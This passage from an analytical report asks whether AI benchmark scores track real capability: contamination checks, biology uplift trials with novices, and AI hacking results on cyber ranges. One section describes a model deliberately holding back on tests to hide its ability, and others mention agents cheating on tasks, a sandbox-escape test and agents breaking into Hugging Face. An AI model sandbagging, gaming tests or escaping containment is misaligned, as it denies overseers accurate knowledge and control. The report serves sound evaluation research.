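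Another way to check for memorization is to remove information that a model should need. *Testset Slot Guessing* hides part of a test item, such as one of the wrong answer options, and asks the model to restore it. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), leading commercial models restore missing options on the general-knowledge test MMLU far more often than they would by chance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a related test that gives a model only the beginning of a problem and asks it to complete the rest. The Chinese model Qwen3 showed strong signs of contamination on this test.

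These tests can show that a model has probably seen the questions, but not how many points it gained from having seen them. A model may also restore a missing option because the option is predictable. Choices-only testing instead removes the question, and mainly detects answers that a model can guess from the options alone.

Song and colleagues tested whether models score higher when information is removed from questions. One copy of a model deleted parts of each question, rewrote the rest and added irrelevant details, and another copy answered from the altered text alone. In other runs, several copies altered the question separately and the answering copy saw all their versions. Many models sometimes did better on the altered questions than on the complete ones. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that scattered clues had led the models to recall the originals.

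Chance could also explain the result, because a score on only 100 questions can easily move by several points. The team tried different numbers of rewriting copies, which gave them more opportunities for a lucky result. Another possible explanation is that a rewriting model may add a useful hint while rephrasing a question.

*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes similar problems in its own check of five safety benchmarks. The check used a two-point threshold, although sampling noise with 200 questions was about seven points. It also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so it could not distinguish a sensible response to a changed question from an arbitrary one.

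### Solving hard tasks and failing easier ones

A model that fails most easy CTFs but solves a few very hard ones may have seen the solutions to those few. The experts' question is based on the assumption that a model that solves a hard task can also solve the easier ones, so looking up this model's hardest solved task in the mapping gives the probability for a much stronger model.

A model will sometimes solve a harder task and fail an easier one by chance. Suppose it has a 70% chance of solving one task and a 30% chance of solving a harder one. If it attempts each once, it will solve only the harder task 9% of the time. A benchmark of 40 tasks contains 780 pairs, so even a model whose score gain is real will produce some of these reversals in almost any run. Repeated attempts help, because luck is a less likely explanation when a model solves a very hard task every time and keeps failing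 much easier ones.

Even a consistent reversal may not be a sign of contamination, since a model with uneven abilities can do better on a hard cryptography task than on a simple web task. The check can also miss contamination. If most leaked answers belong to easy tasks, as Esposito and Zhang expect, the model will still solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, so it will look more capable than it is without failing the check.

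### Statistical tests for memorised text

Language models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Membership-inference tests use this to estimate whether a particular passage was in the training data. Researchers often score these tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a passage from the training data above one from outside it. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect test would score 100%.

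The strongest membership inference tests compare the model with many reference models trained on known data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) found that such a test had an AUC below 70% in practical settings, on models with up to a billion parameters. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured AUCs of about 73% to 89% for the better tests in favourable conditions, but close to chance in others, on models trained to reason at length. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the benchmark. Outsiders often can't run these tests on commercial models, because the developer may not release the model's probabilities.

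A positive result doesn't prove inflation either. Opoku and Banahene found that Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was more confident on the original ARC questions than on rewritten ones, yet it answered both equally well. The difference in confidence might be due to chance, since it was the only positive result among ten comparisons.

For firmer proof, they recommend a 2024 test by Oren and colleagues, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of a benchmark's questions than to a shuffled order. A model that has never seen the file should not consistently favor one order. But this test wouldn't detect a model that learned the answers from separate web pages, which is how most CTF solutions are published.

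### Asking people to judge the work

A fresh set of tasks won't expose a weak grader if the same kind of program marks both sets, but people can check whether work that passed is good. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that uses hidden tests. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers must approve before merging it into the main code.

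The solutions came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' scores by this figure to correct for differences in judgement. If maintainers would accept a model's work on 34% of tasks, for example, its corrected score is 50%.

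Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models' corrected scores were on average 24 points lower than the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style, which would matter little to a criminal, but rejected others because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

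The study gives good evidence of a constant gap, but much weaker evidence that the gap was growing, which would be a sign of decoupling. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster.

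METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their code after a review. A criminal working with an AI model can give it feedback, so the corrected scores may understate what the two could do together.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that automated graders also reject good work, although METR found only one such case in a check of 27 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces the problem to tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change. On a hacking benchmark, the same kind of error would make a model look less dangerous than it is.

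### When a model holds back

Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested can both lower a score. If a model holds back equally on the benchmark and the audit set, both gains shrink and the inflation formula does not detect it, although the model is more capable than either score indicates.

If a model holds back on a public benchmark it recognises but not on the fresh tasks in the audit set, the points it loses can cancel those it gains from leaked answers. For example, if leaked answers add 15 points to its benchmark score and holding back takes 15 away, the benchmark and the audit set will agree, and the tester will conclude that the score is sound. A later model that had seen the same answers but did not hold back would score 15 points higher on the benchmark with no change in skill, and its benchmark and audit results would no longer agree.

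## Biology: test scores and laboratory results

Experts estimated how likely an epidemic would be if an AI model reached a certain result on a virology test. Models reached it years earlier than most of them expected, and a trial then measured how much models of that generation helped novices in a real laboratory.

### The experts' estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%. The participants then answered again under each of 13 assumptions about what AI models could do. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%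 under the assumption that a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The superforecasters gave similar figures.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts had to suppose that a model matched the best of five teams in the first quarter of 2026. Most of them expected models to reach results like this between 2030 and 2040. But the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists by April 2025.

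Taken literally, the survey now implies a 1.5% risk for 2028. But experts who expected the result after 2030 and were asked to imagine it in early 2026 may also have imagined that AI had advanced unexpectedly fast at everything, including practical help in a laboratory. o3 may have passed simply because the test was easier for AI than the experts had thought. If so, 1.5% is too high even if scores were not inflated.

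The survey also asked about a scenario that didn't involve a test. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly less than for the test result. Yet this is surely more dangerous than a model answering questions as well as virologists do. The difference between the two figures is small enough to be noise, and some experts may have been thinking of the help that a strong model would give trained biologists. Even so, the experts seem to have treated a high score as roughly equivalent to the ability it is meant to indicate.

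### What the VCT measures

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the VCT as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, counts 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Developers sometimes use only the text questions, and those scores don't apply to the whole test. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The VCT therefore tests knowledge relevant to risk, but a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through an attack from start to finish.

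Each VCT question has between four and ten statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones. With four statements there are 16 possible combinations, and with ten there are 1,024, so a random guess succeeds at most about 6% of the time. That makes the VCT much harder to guess than WMDP, where some models can score about 50% from the answer options alone. The virologists averaged only 22.2%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. On questions in their own specialties, o3 outperformed 94% of them.

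Leaked answers are also less likely to explain the models' biology scores than their scores on old hacking challenges. Only two of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used had public answers, and the VCT was not one of them. Some participants found questions from those two online.

The closest thing to an audit of the VCT is a set of private, open-ended troubleshooting questions written by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), a model first beat human experts on these questions in mid-2024, and the best models now score almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. AI models graded the answers, which is a weakness. But models have now beaten experts at troubleshooting on paper in two tests with different formats, so their lead on the VCT is probably real.

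### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that lead helps people with no laboratory training. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The team chose these models partly for their VCT scores, and they included o3, which had met the forecasters' condition. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

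The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no protocols or teacher. Their five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial cannot reproduce on its own, which makes it safer to study. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

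The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
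| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, five of 76 people succeeded without AI and four of 77 with it. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates (19% without AI and 40% with it). They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

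The team therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no benefit. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks, and it successfully grew cells about six days earlier. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a participant who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

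### Why a high score helped so little

Hong and colleagues suggest that the VCT and similar tests contain well-formed questions that experts wrote in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. On the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the other group, but did not request the right ones more often.

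Some participants also made little use of the models' abilities. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although laboratory novices often need help with something they can see. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for manual skills that are easier to show than to describe. People who used the models more were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the difference could be due to chance.

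Better models will help novices only a little if they failed mainly because they lacked hands-on practice, but could help a lot if they failed because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial's chat logs by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 advised more accurately, and in one example they recommended the right DNA fragments and method where a mid-2025 model had got both wrong. Nobody has yet measured how many more novices would succeed with the better advice.

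*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence in any case, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the participants without AI grew cells successfully, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five succeeded at either of the other core tasks.

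### Evidence of larger benefits

AI helps novices far more on written tasks than in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave ten people without a science background a series of biology tests, alternating between questions with AI help and questions with only the internet. On the VCT they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, so with AI they did better than the virologists. The models they used included o3 and others that were also in the laboratory trial. Models of about the same generation raised novices' VCT scores by a factor of more than five, but their success at a typical laboratory task by a factor of perhaps 1.4.

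The two ratios are not strictly comparable. Success at growing cells could not rise fivefold, because 55% of people managed it without AI. A fivefold rise was possible on the harder tasks but did not occur. People can also copy a model's answer on a written test, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the work. The models alone often outscored the novices using them.

AISI found a similar effect on laboratory planning. Non-experts who used AI models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio overstates the difference in success rates when successes are common. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 54%, which is still a large gain.

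AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. This is the strongest claim against the trial's result, but it is hard to weigh because AISI has not given the number of participants or the success rate of people without AI. More motivated participants may have both asked the model more questions and worked more carefully. AISI said in 2025 that it aimed to release more of these results, but the posts listed on its website up to the end of October 2026 include no laboratory study of novices.

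AI companies' uplift trials have mostly tested written plans rather than laboratory work. In 2024, OpenAI had 50 biology experts and 50 students plan parts of a biological threat, and found that GPT-4 produced gains too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 showed a notable benefit in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that such trials have often had only eight to ten participants. In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which doctoral-level biologists scored 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable.

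These trials suggest that newer models help more with planning, as one would expect if rising test scores reflected rising skill. But the participants and tasks changed from trial to trial, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared directly. The trials of trained biologists also cover a risk that a study of novices misses. Experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so AI may help them more than novices in a laboratory as well. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organisers calls for studies of expert teams to begin now, because they will be much harder to design.

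### How forecasters used the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject after Active Site contacted it in August 2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the trial's main result before seeing it. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

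The panel also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, both before and after learning the result. A major outbreak was defined here as one that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which is slightly broader than the definition in the first survey. The table compares the two surveys.

| Survey | What the participants knew or assumed | Median chance in 2028 |
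|---|---|---|
| First (46 experts) | No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| First | A model matches the best virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| First | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| First | The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
| Second (77 forecasters) | Trial result not yet known | 0.3% |
| Second (65 of the 77) | Trial result known | 0.2% |
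| Second | A repeat trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Second | A repeat trial finds 50% success with AI | 1.3% |

By the time of the second survey, o3 had already matched virologists on the VCT, the condition under which the first panel had put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5%. The second panel nevertheless started at 0.3%. The panels consisted of different people, and the second may have expected safeguards to hold or may not have known about the VCT result. Still, its starting estimate does not suggest that matching virologists on a test had made an epidemic five times as likely. Its estimate would come close to 1.5% only if half of all novices could complete the core tasks.

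The trial moved the forecasts only slightly, which is reasonable for a small trial of one route to an outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models risk from measured uplift, without using a test score. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also gave significant help in a study of operational planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The laboratory trial can't quite exclude a rise of ten percentage points in success, even on tasks easier than making influenza, because the upper end of the interval for its core tasks corresponds to about 17% success with AI, nearly 11 points more than without it.

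### A gap measured once

The trial is good evidence of a gap in mid-2025 between VCT scores and the practical help models gave novices. The 1.5% estimate inferred from the VCT score was probably too high, at least for attacks by people without training. But the gap may always have existed, as group B in SaferAI's hacking workshop believed was true of capture-the-flag puzzles. To tell a constant gap from decoupling, researchers need both a test score and a laboratory result for at least two generations of models.

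The existing trial does not show whether gains on the VCT still track practical benefit. Repeating it with models from 2024, which scored lower on the VCT, could help. If those models gave novices no help, the later rise in scores came with a small rise in practical benefit. If they already made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the rise in scores brought no extra benefit in the laboratory, which would be decoupling.

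Data of this kind barely exist. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot in which beginners attempted a common laboratory procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. The pilot was too small, and its task too different, to provide the missing data point. The chat-log analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues covers two model generations and found that the advice became more accurate, but it measures the models' recommendations, not what novices achieve with them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, partly because tests built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. The benchmark is closer to laboratory work, but it doesn't involve people doing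 experiments.

The survey's own mapping can't distinguish between newer models either. It has a single threshold, which o3 met in 2025, so it assigns 1.5% to o3 and every stronger model since.

A trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% with one model to 12% with the next. Counting completed steps instead of whole sequences would reduce that number. According to the post on METR's website, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the post's estimates for two biology benchmarks. The post says that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place. It proposes a new trial about every six months because four leading models came out during the first. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study, and the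 forecasters who saw the first result expect 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models.

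## Hacking: test scores and attacks on realistic systems

Hacking is easier to study than laboratory work because a tester can build a copy of a company's network, let successive generations of AI models attack it, and compare the results with the models' benchmark scores. Researchers have done this often enough since 2024 to ask whether results on realistic networks rose along with the scores.

### Cybench from 12.5% to 100%

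Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking tasks on which SaferAI bases its cyber risk models, went from mostly unsolved to fully solved in less than two years. Most of the recent scores come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested each new model.

| Model | Release | One attempt per task | One attempt, regraded | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
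| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 20% | – | 35.9% (10 attempts) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | – | 76.5% (10 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 79% | 89% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | 100% | 100% (30 attempts) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 100% | – |

The last column shows how much a score depends on the number of attempts. Allowing ten attempts nearly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) argues that repeated attempts better represent a motivated attacker, who can also try again.

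The fourth column gives regraded scores because Anthropic found, while testing Mythos Preview, that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, so the earlier scores understated the models' skill. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose ten points after regrading, although part of that gain may come from a change in the task set, since Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 tasks for the earlier scores and 35 for the regraded ones.

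Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in the system card for Opus 4.6. Two months later, Mythos Preview solved every task in all ten attempts, and the company wrote that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

Developers also trained models for this kind of work. Before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, a small research team there improved the model's ability to find and repair flaws in code and to test simulated security systems. The team avoided training that clearly favours attackers, such as writing malware. Sonnet 4.5 then solved more Cybench tasks with one attempt at each than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, solved with ten. By Anthropic's account, the training targeted these skills rather than the benchmark.

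David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, a company that uses AI agents to test its customers' defences, told Axios that the agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks through additional training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater sells a rival way of measuring security, so he has an interest in this view. But if one company can beat every public test in a month, a high score may reflect preparation for the test more than a general advance in hacking.

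### Tasks with no answer to recall

Some tests require finding things that nobody has published, so leaked answers can't explain the results. In one part of CyberGym, a benchmark built from flaws in open-source software, models have to reproduce known flaws from rough descriptions. In a separate part, they have to find flaws that nobody has reported. Claude Sonnet 4 found new flaws in about 2% of the programs it examined, and Anthropic reports 5% for Sonnet 4.5, released four months later. With 30 attempts at each, Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in more than a third of the programs.

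A model that finds a flaw can't necessarily exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6 discovered a set of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a test that gives a model 50 groups of crashes, with five attempts at each. To succeed, the model has to gain enough control of the program to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos Preview did so reliably. Almost all of its successes used the same two bugs, so Anthropic removed them and reran the test, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer, so success on it isn't a complete attack on a Firefox user.

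Live competitions are another source of fresh tasks. In the summer of 2025, agents running on a few dollars per attempt had solved about 6% of the challenges in these competitions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger results from AI in the following season. At the Insomni'hack competition, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The three it could not solve this way involved an eight-gigabyte file that the organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and persuading the organisers in person. At a beginners' event whose organisers thought AI was not much help, an agent that the researchers built and ran afterwards solved 20 challenges in under ten minutes.

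The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. People steered the AI at Insomni'hack, and one team at another European event reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models. The study rests on the researchers' own observations and three interviews. It also reports that the models still fail on unfamiliar mathematics in the hardest cryptography challenges. But the Insomni'hack tasks were new, so players could not have copied the flags from old write-ups. Differences in budget alone also don't convincingly explain such a large rise, from a few easy challenges to nearly all of them.

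### "The Last Ones"

AISI built a test much closer to a real intrusion, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes four connected subnetworks with about 20 machines. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine, through 32 steps in all. AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours.

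Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an earlier AISI report in which GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10.

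With ten attempts each, the gap between three successes and six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence. The first version failed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

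Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart with the same regraded Cybench score. The other tests separate them clearly.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, regraded | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, different bugs exploited | One, unreliably | Four |
| "The Last Ones", average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
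| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | None | 3 of 10 |

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. The agent begins with access that a real attacker would first have to gain, for example by tricking an employee. AISI adds that the ranges have no active defenders, defensive software, or penalties for setting off alarms. Anthropic therefore limits its conclusion to small company networks with weak security, where it thinks Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack on its own. In a separate test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

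However, the results on both ranges probably understate what the models can do with more resources. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and results were still improving at that limit.

### Single skills and complete attacks

Even expert-level CTFs test skills one at a time, as AISI points out, while a real attack needs dozens of steps in a row. Long chains turn small differences in reliability into large ones. Suppose that a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and that one failure ends the attack:

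P(all 32 steps succeed) = p³²

A model with p = 95% finishes 19% of its attacks, and one with p = 99% finishes 72%. On a benchmark of 40 single tasks of the same difficulty, the first would solve 38 on average and the second 39.6, a difference that chance could easily hide. Real attacks are less uniform, because an agent can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But the example shows why a benchmark can miss most of the progress that matters for a complete attack when models already score close to the maximum.

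The results for Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. Within 30 attempts, it solved all the network challenges in Anthropic's suite, which the company considered its closest simulation of real operations. But it got only halfway through "The Last Ones" on average.

Harder single tasks predict the range results better. In AISI's suite of expert-level tasks, Digital Watch reports pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were also the first two models to finish "The Last Ones". The expert-level tasks therefore ranked the models in roughly the right order, but a pass rate of about 50% did not show that another 20 points would bring complete attacks within reach. AISI's basic tasks no longer help even with the ranking, because all the leading models had solved them by February 2026, according to The Decoder.

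Weaker models show a much larger gap. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, tested ten models on DeepRed, a benchmark they built from ten complete virtual machines. Each agent worked from an attacker's computer and had to break into the target and then gain full control of it. Since few agents finish such tasks, the team gave partial credit for checkpoints within each one, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold.

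The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints, and the other nine completed between 5% and 22%. The agents did best on the standard route of breaking in through a vulnerable website and then using a known method to gain higher privileges. They did worst where they had to search widely or use an unusual clue. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, after which many repeated failed commands or started over.

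DeepRed understates what the best models of 2026 could do. The team excluded expensive models to limit costs, used one general agent program for all ten models, and stopped every run after 60 steps. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average. But the machines were of low to moderate difficulty, and all had public write-ups. The models may have trained on those write-ups, yet they still could not carry out most of the attack steps. This suggests a leaked solution helps less when the agent has to perform a whole attack than when it only has to submit a flag.

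Even complete attacks on test machines leave much of the risk unmeasured. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the damage. A benchmark covers the first step and part of the second, so the paper argues against treating a solved task as direct evidence of risk. SaferAI's risk models partly address this by estimating the number of attackers and the damage separately, but they still rely on the benchmark to estimate how the AI model affects each attacker's success.

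### The length of tasks that models can complete

AISI also measures progress by task length. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its single tasks, then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

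The institute is cautious about these figures. It measured human times for only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can't show where the model would begin to fail. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without that cap, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time. The cap makes models comparable, but it understates what the newest ones can do, since they benefit most from higher token limits.

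The February trend doesn't depend on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. METR's separate series on software tasks has a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI has found cheating on its CTF tasks and METR on its software tasks, so both series could include some that went undetected. But cheating on single tasks would not by itself get an agent through a 32-step network, so the range results support the view that much of the trend is real.

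### Later models and the Hugging Face intrusion

The single-skill tests have become less useful with each new model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol scored 94% and 85%. On avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. In longer scenarios, Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, and it solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

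Anthropic's September 2026 system card compares its own models on harder tests, including the Firefox test and others that involve finding or exploiting flaws in real software. Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. These tests still separate models, but they may not for long. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's published figures by the technology company noze, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests Anthropic uses.

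The same review reports that Astra fell to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Leaked answers could explain the drop, because old flaws come with public reports and often with working attack code, but the rebuilt tasks may also be harder. Even if leaks explained the whole drop, a model that can exploit 39% of flaws it has never read about would still have a dangerous skill.

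The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked systems that nobody had set up as an exercise. The intrusion is evidence that their hacking skill carries over to real targets, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was critical, the highest level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI classified the model at that level in September.

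### What a top score now tells an analyst

Contamination inflated some CTF scores, but the inflation looked similar across models of the same generation, and scores also rose sharply on the tests that leaks affect least. Score inflation can't explain the progress from Sonnet 4.5, which reliably solved 16-minute tasks, to Mythos Preview, which completed an attack that would take a professional about 20 hours.

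Nobody has measured how much of the rise in Cybench scores was inflation, because nobody has run the same series of models on new tasks of equal difficulty. Some of the 20-point and 40-point jumps between 2024 and 2025 may have overstated the gain in skill. Since early 2026, the larger error has been that scores understate gains, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same score and a stronger model could only match it.

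The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, concludes that AI systems' hacking ability is advancing faster than the means to measure it. It finds no widely accepted framework for judging how well these systems attack or defend, or for tracking how that changes. Because the systems' behaviour comes with no guarantees, the review treats their results as probabilities, and it warns that this uncertainty makes it hard for governments to match their response to the danger. It still expects the near-term advantage to go to attackers, whose work is easier to compress into fewer, faster steps than defenders' work.

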